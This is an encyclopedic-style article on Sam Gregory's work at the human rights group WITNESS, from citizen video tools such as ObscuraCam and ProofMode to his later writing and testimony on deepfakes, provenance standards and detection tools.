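# Sam Gregory's leadership of WITNESS and his public writing on generative AI

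## WITNESS and Gregory's work on human rights video before deepfakes, 2000 to 2017

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and researcher who worked from 2000 to 2026 at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses and use the footage. He led its programmes for many years and became its executive director in early 2023. Outside the human rights field he is best known for his work on deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person or event appears real when it is not. He started WITNESS's deepfakes initiative, Prepare, Don't Panic, in 2018 and gave a TED talk on deepfakes in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory* now lists him as a visiting scholar at American University and a board member of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian.

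Gregory's work before 2018 is mostly about a problem with phone video, and much of what he later proposed about AI began as an answer to that problem.

### WITNESS and Gregory's posts there

In 1991 a bystander, George Holliday, filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. The musician Peter Gabriel co-founded WITNESS the following year with the Reebok Foundation for Human Rights and a lawyers' group now called Human Rights First. Gabriel's *WITNESS*, a page on his website, traces the idea to the worldwide reaction to Holliday's tape. At first WITNESS planned to give activists cameras. According to the Skoll Foundation's *Police Violence, Video, and Truth Telling at WITNESS*, Gillian Caldwell, who became executive director in 1998, saw that her partners also needed training in how to film a compelling story and get it to people with the power to act. WITNESS has never been a large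 organisation. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Witness Inc* show revenue of $3.2 million in the year to June 2017 and $8.7 million in the year to June 2023.

Gregory joined WITNESS in 2000. He was lead editor of a 2005 handbook on video advocacy, taught a graduate course on the subject at the Harvard Kennedy School for nine years, and sat on the Technology Advisory Board of the International Criminal Court. The filings list him as Program Director every year from 2015 to 2022.

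Gregory probably became executive director in February 2023, though some sources say April. WITNESS announced the appointment on 4 April, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Sam Gregory finally in the lead at Witness* (2023), but the Press Herald had already quoted him as executive director in March, in a report on fake images of Donald Trump's arrest. When WITNESS announced his departure, it said he would have held the post for three and a half years by 28 August 2026. That points to a start around the end of February 2023, though three and a half years is a round figure. The filings list his predecessor, Yvette Alberdingk Thijm, as executive director until June 2023, so the two overlapped on paper.

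Gregory's doctoral thesis for the University of Westminster, *From Social Media to Deepfakes* (Gregory, 2024), gives the fullest account of his thinking in these years. In it, he reviews twelve of his own publications from 2012 to 2022 and assesses their effect on companies, technical standards and other activists. The assessment is his own account and should be read that way. He is fairly frank about weak points, calling the method of his earliest papers "more opaque than necessary". The citation counts in his appendix are modest, with 65 for his most cited article and nine for the 2015 essay that sets out his central problem most clearly.

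### What video is for, and why people dispute it

Human rights groups use video as testimony, advocacy and legal evidence. Testimony can be a victim describing what happened or a bystander's footage of it. For advocacy, an editor cuts footage for people who can change something. Gregory calls this "smart narrowcasting", which means tailoring a video to one specific audience, such as a parliamentary committee, instead of hoping it goes viral. When video is used as legal evidence, a court will want to know when and where it was filmed and who has handled the file since (the chain of custody).

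Gregory recalls in the thesis that he largely played down video's use as legal evidence in a 2012 book chapter. The war in Syria led him to give it more emphasis, and he credits WITNESS colleagues, notably Kelly Matheson, with much of the practical work on evidentiary video.

Syria also showed that denying footage is much easier than verifying it. WITNESS's *Why Proof?* (2017) recounts that when footage of chemical attacks reached the UN Security Council's debates, Syria's president Bashar al-Assad and the Russian government claimed that the attacks on video had been "staged". Investigators at the Syrian Archive, a group that verifies footage of the war, compared the buildings, mountain ridges, trees and minarets in a clip with satellite imagery and listened for regional accents.

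Some of the doubt was reasonable, though, and editors were right not to trust clips of unknown origin on sight. Gregory (2014), in *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted*, pointed to false images that spread quickly during breaking news, and to a colleague's example of protest video that might have come from Venezuela, Colombia or Mexico. He also noted that Syria alone had by then produced more than half a million videos that might document abuses, most of them with no named creator and no information about where or when they were filmed.

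### Being seen and staying hidden

Supplying more information is dangerous for many frontline witnesses, the people who film abuses where they happen, even though it is the obvious remedy. Gregory (2015), in *Technology and Citizen Witnessing*, asked readers to imagine that they had just used a phone in a repressive state to film a protest or the testimony of someone police had assaulted.

They could upload the clip to YouTube or Facebook immediately, when it might draw attention in time to matter. But the police could see it there too, so the uploader would need to blur the faces and stay anonymous. They could instead save the clip for an investigator or a court, but then they would have to leave in the faces, location and time, because the footage would fail basic authentication without them. They might also want to do both, but the makers of the consumer tools they used hadn't planned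 for either purpose.

Protest footage could endanger the people who filmed it or appeared in it. Gregory quoted a Syrian activist, "Rafeeq", whose friends had been arrested at checkpoints after demonstrations. While one of them was being tortured, an interrogator asked whether he had joined a protest. When he denied it, the interrogator played him footage that clearly showed his face. Activists had filmed and uploaded such footage themselves. RFE/RL reported similar efforts in Iran and Belarus, sometimes with facial recognition, and in Kazakhstan, where the authorities went after people who had filmed police firing live rounds. Gregory added that someone could take that risk for nothing, since the clip might go unnoticed among the half million others.

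Gregory's answer was to give witnesses control over metadata, the information about time, place and device that travels with a file. People distrusted metadata after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, and Gregory thought the distrust was fair. He mentioned drone strikes planned from phone metadata, and women whose stalkers had located them through the women's own pictures. But he argued that the same data could protect a witness's credibility if the witness decided when to attach it. He wanted platforms to keep people private by default, let them blur faces and use pseudonyms, and let them add proof when they wanted to.

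This works well enough during filming but less well afterwards, because whoever receives the data can keep it, pass it on or be forced to hand it over. Gregory saw part of this problem. In the same essay, he treats government surveillance as a further layer of risk and ends by asking for legal protection as well as better tools.

### ObscuraCam and ProofMode

WITNESS worked with the Guardian Project, a group of developers who make secure mobile apps, to build tools for both halves of the problem. Gregory supervised WITNESS's part of the work.

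The ObscuraCam app hides people by finding their faces automatically and then pixelating them, blacking them out or covering them with a comic nose and glasses, according to Guardian Project's *ObscuraCam*. It also removes the GPS location and the phone's make and model, which protects the person behind the camera. WITNESS (2012) demonstrated a second version in March of that year, which extended face-blurring to video.

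ObscuraCam was meant to persuade companies as well as to serve activists. WITNESS's *Cameras Everywhere*, a 2011 report that Gregory co-edited, had complained that no video-sharing site or hardware maker let users blur a face. In July 2012 YouTube introduced a blurring tool, and WITNESS's *Visual Anonymity and YouTube's New Blurring Tool* (2012) welcomed it as a step the organisation had urged for years. Gregory goes further in his thesis, writing that the research behind ObscuraCam informed YouTube's decision. The dates are consistent with this and the lobbying is documented, but the claim that the research influenced YouTube is Gregory's own.

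ProofMode, by contrast, adds information. It grew out of InformaCam, which WITNESS and the Guardian Project released in late 2013, according to WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen*. In his 2014 essay, Gregory argued that a specialist app was not enough, because a bystander who films a beating, as George Holliday did, will not have a human rights app on his phone, and if he does, the app may mark him out as an activist. Gregory proposed building the function into ordinary cameras and social networks instead, as an "eyewitness" or "proof" mode that people could choose to switch on. He admitted that companies were unlikely to build it for human rights work alone, so he also pitched it for newsrooms, insurance claims and farm workers whose employers cheated them on hours.

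The Guardian Project released ProofMode for Android on 24 February 2017. Its developer, n8fr8 (2017), explained in *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”* that InformaCam and its successor CameraV had been too complex, and that people had to remember to open the app in a crisis. ProofMode runs in the background while people use their normal camera. Whenever the user takes a picture or video, it leaves the original file unchanged and saves a separate record of the time, the location (if switched on), the network and Wi-Fi details, the phone's language setting and a unique device number. The user can later share everything, the record without the picture, or only a few short strings of characters. Those strings fit in a text message, so they can help show that the footage existed at a certain time even where there is no internet.

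ObscuraCam and ProofMode conflict when used on the same clip because ObscuraCam removes the location and details about the phone that ProofMode collects. Blurring one face also changes the file, so the blurred copy no longer matches the proof that ProofMode made at the moment of filming. A witness can publish the blurred copy and keep the original safe, which is the third option in Gregory's essay. But then the public sees the version without the proof and has to trust whoever holds the original.

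ProofMode also departed somewhat from Gregory's opt-in mode, because its developers hoped that users would install it and forget about it. They required no account or lasting identity, but a device number and a list of places can still identify a person quite well without a name. They also signed the records but did not encrypt them, so a phone that police seize at one of Rafeeq's checkpoints might hold a readable log of where its owner had filmed.

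### Distant witnessing

The people who check or pass on such footage are often far from the event. In a 2015 article, Gregory introduced the term "distant witnessing" for active participation in human rights witnessing from a distance. This includes joining a live-stream to support the person filming, working out a clip's location from satellite images, and remixing footage for a campaign, but not watching the news.

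In 2015 he launched Mobil-Eyes Us, a project to try out live-streaming with favela activists in Brazil. The old conflict came back, since a live-stream gives no time to blur anything. His thesis gives two accounts of the outcome that are hard to reconcile. In one place he writes that streaming led to self-surveillance that worked against the activists' aims, and in another that the activists avoided the self-surveillance of the Occupy protests by being careful about what they showed.

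### Fakes, denials and signatures

People also reuse images to deceive. In a 2016 book chapter, Gregory wrote about "reincarnated images", pictures from one country or conflict that reappear as news from another. He later called them shallowfakes, a term for deceptive media made without AI, such as an old video presented as a new event. In a deepfake, AI makes or alters the media itself.

Both kinds of fake help people deny real footage. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains because real evidence can be dismissed as fake. The Syrian government's claims show that the tactic does not depend on AI, though deepfakes make such denials easier to believe.

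The two broad technical responses are detection and provenance. A detection tool is software that examines a finished file and estimates whether AI made or altered it. It needs no help from the person who filmed, but its estimate can be wrong. Provenance is a record of how a piece of media was made, edited and distributed. ProofMode starts this record at the moment of filming, so the person filming has to cooperate and accept whatever exposure comes with that. A missing record doesn't show that footage is fake, because most genuine footage has never had one.

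Cryptographic signing makes a provenance record hard to tamper with. ProofMode first runs the file through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any file into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing a single pixel value produces a completely different fingerprint. The app then signs the media and the sensor record with a private key, a secret number stored on the phone. Anyone who has the matching public key can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. If the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, neither the file nor the record has changed since the holder of that key signed them. C2PA, an industry standard for provenance that Gregory later helped develop, relies on the same principle.

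None of this shows that the content is true. A video of actors can carry a valid signature, and so can a video of another screen. A signature would therefore not refute Assad's claim of staging. It would be stronger evidence against a claim that the footage came from another war, provided that the recorded time and place were right. In ProofMode, the key belongs to one installation of the app and not to a named person, so it can link two clips to the same phone without showing who held it.

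Even the recorded time and place are reliable only on an unmodified phone, since someone who has altered the device can feed the app a false location. Within weeks of the launch, the Guardian Project began using SafetyNet, a Google service whose servers sign a statement about whether the phone has been modified and add a timestamp to the fingerprint. This made records harder to forge, but it also meant that a witness's proof depended partly on trusting Google.

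## Programme director: preparing for deepfakes, 2018 to 2022

### The June 2018 meeting

On 11 June 2018 WITNESS and First Draft, a Harvard project on misinformation, brought together thirty technologists, AI researchers, human rights researchers and journalists to discuss deepfakes. Gregory was the contact for the resulting report, WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), and he lists it among his publications. The report summarises the discussion among all thirty participants, so its recommendations are not his alone.

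The participants disagreed about how worried to be. Some researchers thought people were overstating the threat, since detecting a fake was then easier than making a good one, and they expected detection to keep up. Others, who worked at platforms or with vulnerable communities, pointed out that faked images were already setting off communal riots. The report also records the observation that being unable to prove real material is real is a bigger worry than fakery itself, which Gregory's work on Syria had prepared him for.

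The meeting produced eight recommendations. WITNESS took charge of research into tracking a file's provenance from capture to sharing without endangering vulnerable people or shutting them out. Other recommendations were to model the threats to particular groups, to have forensic experts and open-source investigators learn each other's methods, and to write playbooks for likely crises. Perhaps the most practical was to ask platforms for reverse video search. Investigators could often debunk a recycled photo in 30 seconds with reverse image search, but for video they could only search for still thumbnails. Reverse video search would help with shallowfakes, which were far more common than deepfakes, though it would do little against a new deepfake.

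WITNESS admitted that the participants came mainly from Silicon Valley and the United States, and their priorities reflected this. They ranked communication between the AI industry and affected communities in the lowest group of possible measures, alongside blockchain. Gregory and his colleagues spent much of the next three years working on that communication.

WITNESS (2018) announced deepfakes as a new area of work the following month, and this work became Prepare, Don't Panic. Gregory also used the slogan in the title of a 2018 essay for the World Economic Forum, *Heard about deepfakes? Don't panic. Prepare*.

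### The case against panic

Gregory based his argument against panic on how people were using deepfakes, which was mostly to sexually abuse women. The 2018 report mentions the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose face someone had put into a pornographic clip. The press coverage collected on WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* page includes a CNN report on the growing number of deepfakes online, with a headline that ends "Most are porn". Deepfakes of politicians got more attention but were rare. VICE called them "a Problem That Doesn't Exist" in a headline about Facebook's policy against political deepfakes.

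WITNESS didn't always keep to this. Only one of the 27 threat scenarios in the 2018 report is specifically about gender-based attacks, and it concerns the credibility of activists and journalists. In December 2019, WITNESS still warned against hasty fixes for "a deepfakes problem that does not yet exist", although the problem already existed for Ayyub.

The first of the initiative's twelve recommendations is to "de-escalate rhetoric", because "our words create many of the harms we fear". In Gregory's view, talk of the "end of truth" makes false denials easier to believe, which increases the liar's dividend even when nobody has made a fake.

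Some evidence supports this. WITNESS cites a 2017 Dartmouth study in which a general warning about false news made people less likely to believe true headlines. But the study tested written headlines, so it makes a similar effect plausible for video without showing how large it would be. The argument also depends on convincing fakes being rare, because a warning about them is accurate once they are common.

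### Starting from human rights

Gregory instead started from existing rights law and from the attacks journalists and activists already faced, such as invented affairs, sexualised images and official denials. Article 7 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, promises equality before the law. If courts begin to expect forensic proof that a video is genuine, people who cannot pay an expert lose some of that equality, even if nobody shows the court a deepfake.

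He also wanted to consult people at risk before anyone built the new systems. A July 2019 concept note from WITNESS (2019) puts threat modelling with at-risk communities first among its five areas of work, with a focus on participants from outside the US. That year WITNESS held a national meeting in Brazil and, in November, a workshop with the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights. *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* (Johnson, 2020) describes the workshop. WITNESS's Asia-Pacific team organised a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in March 2020, which *Deepfakes* (WITNESS, 2020) describes. Gregory's colleagues did much of this work. A one-day meeting of experts is a fairly limited form of consultation, and it gives the participants no power over what companies build.

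Asking early matters because of a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what effects it will have, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. People who have lived through government surveillance or online incitement can at least make better guesses about those effects.

Gregory also wanted to examine the harms of proposed remedies as closely as those of deepfakes. The participants in 2018 worried that even a false-positive rate of 0.001 would be a serious problem on a large platform. At that rate, a detection tool would wrongly flag a thousand in every million genuine videos, and some of those might be evidence of abuses. YouTube had already deleted videos of the war in Syria while under pressure to remove extremist material.

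### Ticks or It Didn't Happen

WITNESS applied this kind of scrutiny to provenance in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, published in December 2019. Gregory wrote it with Gabi Ivens, a fellow who spent ten months at WITNESS, and he puts his own share at half. Ivens conducted all the interviews cited in its notes. The research covered 21 interviews and seven tools that, like ProofMode, sign media at the moment of capture. Gregory and Ivens expected phones and platforms to build in similar features. They used the term "authenticity infrastructure" for the devices, standards and platform features that record and display provenance, and set out fourteen dilemmas about it.

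Dilemma 1 is about who can take part. One of the tools, Amber Authenticate, worked mainly with American police, building signatures into officers' body cameras. An officer's video of a protest would carry proof that a protester's video of the same events lacked. The developers told Ivens they did not want people to distrust unsigned media, but courts and viewers might come to expect signatures anyway. Gregory and Ivens call this a "ratchet effect", in which new technology raises the standard of proof for people who cannot safely meet it.

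A made-up example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 50 of 100 videos are genuine and fakes never carry a valid signature. If only 5 of the genuine videos are signed, 45 of the 95 unsigned videos are genuine, or 47%, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a video is fake. If 45 of the genuine videos are signed, only 5 of the 55 unsigned videos are genuine, or 9%. Viewers would then have good reason to doubt a protester whose phone is too old to sign her video, even though she has done nothing differently.

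*Ticks* ends by asking that people be able to opt out "without prejudice". That is very hard to arrange if signatures are both common and reliable, because people then have reason to doubt anything unsigned.

Dilemma 3 is that the same tools can encourage some people to speak and silence others. Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old in Syria, used an app called Truepic to record a 56-second appeal to Donald Trump. People on Twitter had accused him of lying about where he was, and he could answer them with the app's verification page. Al Jazeera then carried the video. Activists in Yemen who used a similar app, Tella, switched off its metadata feature because they were afraid it would identify them. Governments might also make signatures compulsory. Tanzania already required bloggers with large followings to register and pay about two million shillings in fees, which had driven many of them offline.

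Switching off the metadata may not be enough either. Every camera sensor has tiny irregularities that leave a pattern in its images, and with enough pictures an expert can match the pattern to one device. If an activist signs one video and posts another anonymously from the same phone, someone could connect the two.

Dilemma 8 concerns the power of platforms. If a platform ranks authenticated posts higher, people who opt out lose their audience. People might also upload sensitive footage just to get it authenticated, and police could then demand it from the company. Viewers may also misread authentication marks. YouTube found that nearly a third of its users took the tick on verified channels as an endorsement of the content, when it only confirmed who owned the channel.

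Dilemma 13 is about modified phones, which people in China and Myanmar use to get around censorship and install blocked apps. But a modified phone can also feed an app a false location. Truepic and Serelay, another of the tools, accept media from these phones and attach a warning. The warning is technically fair, but it makes people look less trustworthy for having avoided their government's censorship.

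These are mostly predictions, which Gregory and Ivens support with analogies and what developers told them. Most of the named interviewees are developers, academics or lawyers, and the account of the Yemeni activists comes from Tella's maker, Raphael Mimoun. That is a real gap in a project about people at risk. The regional meetings partly filled it, but those in Pretoria and Kuala Lumpur came too late to shape the research.

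WITNESS summed up its position as "Prepare, don't panic, but don't over prepare, either."

### The Content Authenticity Initiative and C2PA

By then companies had begun to build systems for authenticating media. Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times had just announced the Content Authenticity Initiative, and WITNESS co-authored the initiative's 2020 white paper. In a May 2020 blog post, Gregory drew on the fourteen dilemmas to ask how tracking media at scale could support free expression instead of harming it (WITNESS, 2020). In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Truepic and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write a shared technical standard.

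Gregory co-chaired C2PA's Threats and Harms Taskforce. A threat here is someone defeating the system, for example by filming a fake video on a screen so that the camera signs it as a new recording. But the system can also do harm when it works as designed. A signature on a video of a politician taking a bribe could help convict the politician, or it could lead a corrupt police officer to the person who filmed it. An ordinary security review is designed to catch forged recordings and could easily miss the danger to the person filming.

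In his thesis, Gregory credits *Ticks* with influencing the white paper, C2PA's standards and debates about regulation. His co-authorship and his work on the taskforce show that he took part. C2PA's specification also fits what he had asked for, since it leaves provenance optional and does not require creators to give their names.

It is harder to show that *Ticks* was the reason. When Ivens interviewed Truepic in December 2018, a year before *Ticks* came out, the company already kept pictures private by default and let users hide their exact location. The other developers also told her they wanted signing to be optional. Companies that sell phones and software have their own reasons not to force identification on customers. Gregory probably helped keep these options in the standard and get the harms written down, but the companies might well have made most of the same decisions without him.

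The ratchet effect and the power of platforms remained largely outside C2PA's control. A technical standard can specify what goes into a file and which parts are optional, but it cannot determine how a judge treats a video with no record or stop a platform from ranking that video lower.

### Two videos from Myanmar

In February 2021, a woman in Myanmar's capital filmed herself leading an exercise class while a military convoy drove up behind her to arrest members of parliament at the start of a coup. The video was real, but Gregory (2021) recounts in *Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of 'Deepfake'* that for the first few days amateur investigators online argued about whether she had used a green screen, often borrowing the vocabulary of forensic experts.

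In an essay for WIRED, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Deepfake Danger Is Less About the Videos Themselves*, Gregory reports that journalists and human rights defenders, some of them from Myanmar, feared "having to relentlessly prove what's real". He adds that some of Trump's supporters dismissed his concession speech as a deepfake. Gregory concludes that people should not replace "seeing is believing" with "seeing is not believing" as their default.

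The other video was harder to judge. In March 2021 the Myanmar television channel Myawaddy showed Phyo Min Thein, a senior politician whom the military had arrested, confessing that he had given Aung San Suu Kyi silk, dollars and gold bars. His face looked distorted and his voice sounded wrong. The historian Thant Myint-U, who had met him dozens of times, wrote in a tweet quoted by KrASIA that it did not sound like him at all.

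Many people concluded that the video was a deepfake, and some ran it through online detection tools. Tech Monitor reported that Deepware's tool classed it as fake with 98% certainty, while another company, Sensity, found that it was not fake. Forensic experts WITNESS consulted could not be sure. Gregory thought a forced confession more likely, perhaps read from a teleprompter, and he told Coconuts (*Is this guy for real?*) that compression could explain the visual flaws. In July, Gregory (2021) still wrote only that it "probably wasn't a deepfake" in *Pre-Empting a Crisis*. A later MediaCommons note, *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, states outright that the tools had been wrong.

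A detection tool learns from a particular collection of fakes, and its score reflects how closely a new video resembles them. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean the odds are 49 to 1 that the video is fake. Heavy compression can give a genuine video flaws like those in a fake, and it destroys traces that an expert would look for. The optimism some researchers had about detection in 2018 looks misplaced, at least for members of the public checking a poor copy on a free website.

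Even a perfect tool for analysing pixels could not have determined whether the prisoner had spoken freely, which was the important question. If the video was a genuine recording of a forced confession, the label "real" could have helped the military by making the confession look true, while the label "fake" could have hidden evidence that the military had coerced him.

The two videos are good examples of confusion, but neither is a clear example of the liar's dividend. Amateurs online doubted the exercise video, and the doubts about the confession went against the military's interests. Gregory's first title claims that authoritarian regimes "could exploit" such confusion, which is reasonable as a forecast.

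### Unequal access to forensic skill

The confession also led Gregory to argue, in his second WIRED essay of 2021, *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*, that the world had to prepare for false claims of fakery as well as for fakes. According to a university summary of the essay, the detectors gave scores of over 90%, but there were compelling arguments that the video was authentic. People in Myanmar could get a score in minutes but had almost nobody to help them interpret it.

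Participants in the meetings that WITNESS (2021) held in the US, Brazil, Africa and Asia had raised the same problem, asking whether detection tools would suit conditions outside "the centers of power" and who would get to use them. A forger with access to a detection tool can keep adjusting a fake until it passes, but if developers restrict access to prevent this, the journalists who most need the tool may be left out. WITNESS changed its recommendations accordingly, from calling for "shared detection systems" in December 2019 to later calling for "global equity in access".

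Gregory brought these ideas together in a March 2022 article in the journal *Journalism*. He argues that deepfakes, the rhetoric about them, and the proposed solutions all affect frontline witnesses and civic journalists. A witness can therefore lose credibility without anyone making a deepfake of her, because an official calls her video fake or because her phone cannot produce the expected record. The article draws on expert meetings and qualitative research, so it is good evidence of what journalists and activists feared, but much weaker evidence of how often those things happened.

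In his thesis, Gregory connects the article to a wider worry about who decides what is real. As disputes over video become more technical, forensic experts gain influence over lawyers and ordinary activists. In the United States, government or law enforcement agencies helped fund most of the laboratories that trained those experts, and many graduates went on to work for those agencies. A newsroom or human rights group trying to prove that a video of police violence was genuine would be competing with the police for experts.

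## Executive director in 2023: the TED talk and its three proposals

As executive director, Gregory led a strategic plan called "Fortify the Truth", according to his speaker biography. Its aim was to help people who film abuses make videos that others can trust, since generative AI (software that produces images, audio, video or text on request) had made fakes easy to make. WITNESS held workshops under the same name in Nairobi in March 2023 and in Bogotá in August, each with more than twenty journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists. Gregory's colleagues Raquel Vazquez Llorente, Jacobo Castellanos and Nkem Agunwa wrote up the Nairobi workshop. In June, WITNESS (2023) also published recommendations calling for fair access to detection tools and for human rights to shape the design of watermarks and provenance systems. Much of what Gregory told TED and Congress that autumn was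 therefore WITNESS policy as well as his own view.

### Why viewers can't be left to spot fakes

Gregory spoke at TED Democracy in November 2023. WITNESS's *Sam Gregory on AI and Trust at TED Democracy* (2023) describes the talk as a case for shifting the burden of spotting fakes from viewers to whole systems.

In *When AI Can Fake Reality, Who Can You Trust?*, Gregory told the audience that any tip they knew for spotting a deepfake was already out of date. Early deepfakes didn't blink, but later ones did, and image generators had mostly stopped drawing hands with six fingers. These clues are software faults that disappear as developers improve the software, so viewers who still rely on them will trust better fakes.

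He gave more evidence to the House of Representatives the same month. *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (Gregory, 2023) cites research showing that people are bad at recognising cloned voices, simulated faces and swapped faces. In one study, people detected deepfake speech 73% of the time, which is too unreliable for a newsroom but doesn't mean people are helpless. He also told the House that most people still couldn't make convincing video of a complex scene. The claim that every tip was outdated was therefore slightly overstated for video in 2023, but it was good advice about what not to teach.

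The other half of his argument is that people can dismiss real media as fake. He told the House that this "liar's dividend" was the most common kind of incident in WITNESS's work on suspected deepfakes. WITNESS works with the people whose footage governments most want to discredit, so its cases probably overstate how common the problem is elsewhere.

Gregory concludes from these two points that the remedies must be structural. He asks for detection tools for the people who need them, provenance that respects people's rights, and a "pipeline of responsibility" that runs from the makers of AI models to the platforms where people see the results. People's inability to spot fakes by eye doesn't show that any of these proposals will work, so each needs its own justification.

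His message is also in some tension with his earlier advice to tone down the rhetoric. Gregory knew the risk and warned that panic helps those who want "a fog of confusion". But he had also decided that preparation could no longer wait, and he told both houses of Congress that it was time to act.

### The Rapid Response Force and three recordings

Gregory illustrated the talk with cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS began piloting in March 2023. Journalists and fact-checkers send WITNESS suspect media, which it passes to forensic experts and companies who donate their time. Gregory told senators in written answers, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the Force had recently taken cases in Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and that a number of its cases were audio.

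All three cases in the talk were audio recordings that people claimed were deepfakes. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) probably describes the one from Sudan. In May 2023 a Twitter account belonging to Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, posted audio of him amid rumours that he was dead. The experts tested it with a model trained on more than a million examples of synthetic speech. Gregory said in the talk that they had proved it authentic "almost without a shadow of a doubt", while Rest of World reported only that it was "very likely authentic".

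The weaker wording is safer. A model of this kind can show that a recording doesn't resemble the synthetic speech it was trained on, but speech cloned by a new method might not resemble it either. Even a genuine recording wouldn't prove that Dagalo was alive, because it could be old.

The experts couldn't reach a conclusion about the recording from West Africa. It had background noise, and they had only the version on Twitter to work from.

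The Indian case is more complicated than the talk suggested. Gregory described one leaked clip of a politician, who claimed it was made entirely with AI. Gregory said the experts had found it at least partly real. Rest of World, which brought the case to the Force, reported on two clips. K. Annamalai, the Bharatiya Janata Party's leader in Tamil Nadu, released both in April 2023. In a noisy 26-second clip, the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In a clearer 56-second clip, he seemed to disparage his party and praise Annamalai's. Thiagarajan said both were fabricated.

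Three teams tested the clips independently:

| Team | Noisy 26-second clip | Clearer 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive, though the voice sounded as if it might be AI | Authentic |
| University of Naples Federico II | First part authentic, the rest uncertain, perhaps because of noise | Authentic |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

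Gregory's "at least partly real" fairly summarizes the two clips together, or what the Naples team found. But his audience would have concluded that the experts had caught a politician in a lie, which is true only of the clearer clip. The corruption allegation was in the noisy clip, where one team sided with Thiagarajan and another couldn't tell.

The "almost an hour" of speech that Gregory mentioned was 50 minutes of clean audio, which the Naples team took from three of Thiagarajan's speeches on YouTube, including one at the Oxford Union. The team measured how far the voice in each clip was from this reference, and treated the clip as authentic if the distance was below a set threshold. This method is good for a finance minister but not much use to a village activist who has never given a recorded speech.

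DeepMedia's chief executive argued that no current text-to-speech system could easily produce English with that southern Indian accent so well. Reality Defender pointed to filler words and changes of emotion. Those were sensible grounds in 2023, but like the six-fingered hand, they depend on what software could not yet do. Experts' clues last longer than laypeople's, but they also stop working as software improves.

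### Detection for the people who need it

Gregory's first proposal is to get detection tools, and the skills to use them, to journalists, community leaders and election officials. He calls their current lack of access a gap in "detection equity". In the talk, he described trying an online detector that correctly flagged the well-known AI image of the Pope in a puffer jacket but classified an Easter bunny picture he had generated for his children as human-made.

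Errors like this happen partly because the methods of making fakes keep changing. The first face-swap deepfakes came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fakes and another is trained to detect them. Many newer tools use diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. The two methods can leave different traces, and a detector trained on one may miss the other. Compression on social media can also remove the traces. A tool designed to detect AI won't flag a manual edit or a genuine video with a false caption. A journalist can't tell from a score of 0.76 or 0.87 which of these problems applies.

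Gregory said in his TED talk that detection tools would be 85 to 95% effective in the best circumstances. In his written testimony to the House that month, he gave a lower ceiling of 85 to 90% accuracy for detection at scale, even with several techniques combined. He didn't define effectiveness or accuracy in either place, and the figures depend heavily on how those terms are defined.

In an example with invented numbers, a newsroom checks 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake, with a tool that is right 90% of the time on both real and fake clips. The tool catches 45 of the fakes but also flags 95 of the 950 real clips, so only 45 of the 140 flagged clips, or about 32%, are fake. That share rises to 50% at 95% accuracy and falls to about 23% at 85%. At 90% accuracy, the tool is much better at clearing clips, since only 5 of the 860 it passes are fake.

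The result depends heavily on which clips people check. If journalists submit only suspicious clips and half of those are fake, 90% of the flagged ones will be fake. That supports Gregory's view that detection is for trained people with a particular question, not for scanning everything on a platform. But if most disputed clips are real, as his remark about WITNESS's casework suggests, false positives become a problem again. With 200 fakes among 1,000 disputed clips, 80 of the 260 flagged clips would be real. Each of those 80 errors could give a wrongdoer an apparently scientific reason to dismiss real footage.

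Running a second tool helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the newsroom with 50 fakes, about 81% of the clips that two fully independent tools both flagged would be fake. Real detectors may have been trained on similar data and fail on the same noisy files, so the gain would usually be smaller. Using several teams is still a sensible precaution for the Force, and in the Indian case it revealed a disagreement that a single score would have hidden.

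Gregory does not want to make the best detection tools public, because forgers could test their fakes against them, so somebody has to decide who gets access. Election officials can work for a government that is rigging the election, and some journalists work for state propaganda channels.

His answer to senators was "gradient releases", an idea from the AI researcher Irene Solaiman. Developers can choose among many levels of access between fully closed and fully open. This is a reasonable way to think about the choice, but it doesn't settle who should decide or how a small newsroom in Sudan would apply for access. The Force partly avoids the problem because the experts keep the tools and send the journalist only their findings. But WITNESS then has to decide who gets help, and the volunteers can take only a limited number of cases.

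### How a video came to be, not who made it

Gregory's second proposal is provenance, a "recipe" that stays with a file and records how AI was used, where humans and other tools were involved, and how the file was distributed. He expects AI to play some part in most of what people make, so labeling a file only "AI" or "not AI" will give viewers little information. He compared the recipe to the details TikTok already shows about the filter, sound and other clips used in a video, though those details aren't secure and don't follow the video elsewhere.

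In his written testimony to the Senate, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Gregory (2023) separates three techniques that people often lump together as "watermarking". Visible labels are easy to understand but easy to crop out. Invisible watermarks are signals hidden in the pixels or introduced during a model's training. Signed metadata, as in C2PA, can hold a full record of how the content was made. He thinks a workable system will need signed metadata and some visible or hidden mark for AI content.

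Hidden watermarks had practical problems in 2023. One company's detector might not recognize another company's watermark. With some open-source image generators, a user could remove the watermark by deleting a single line of code.

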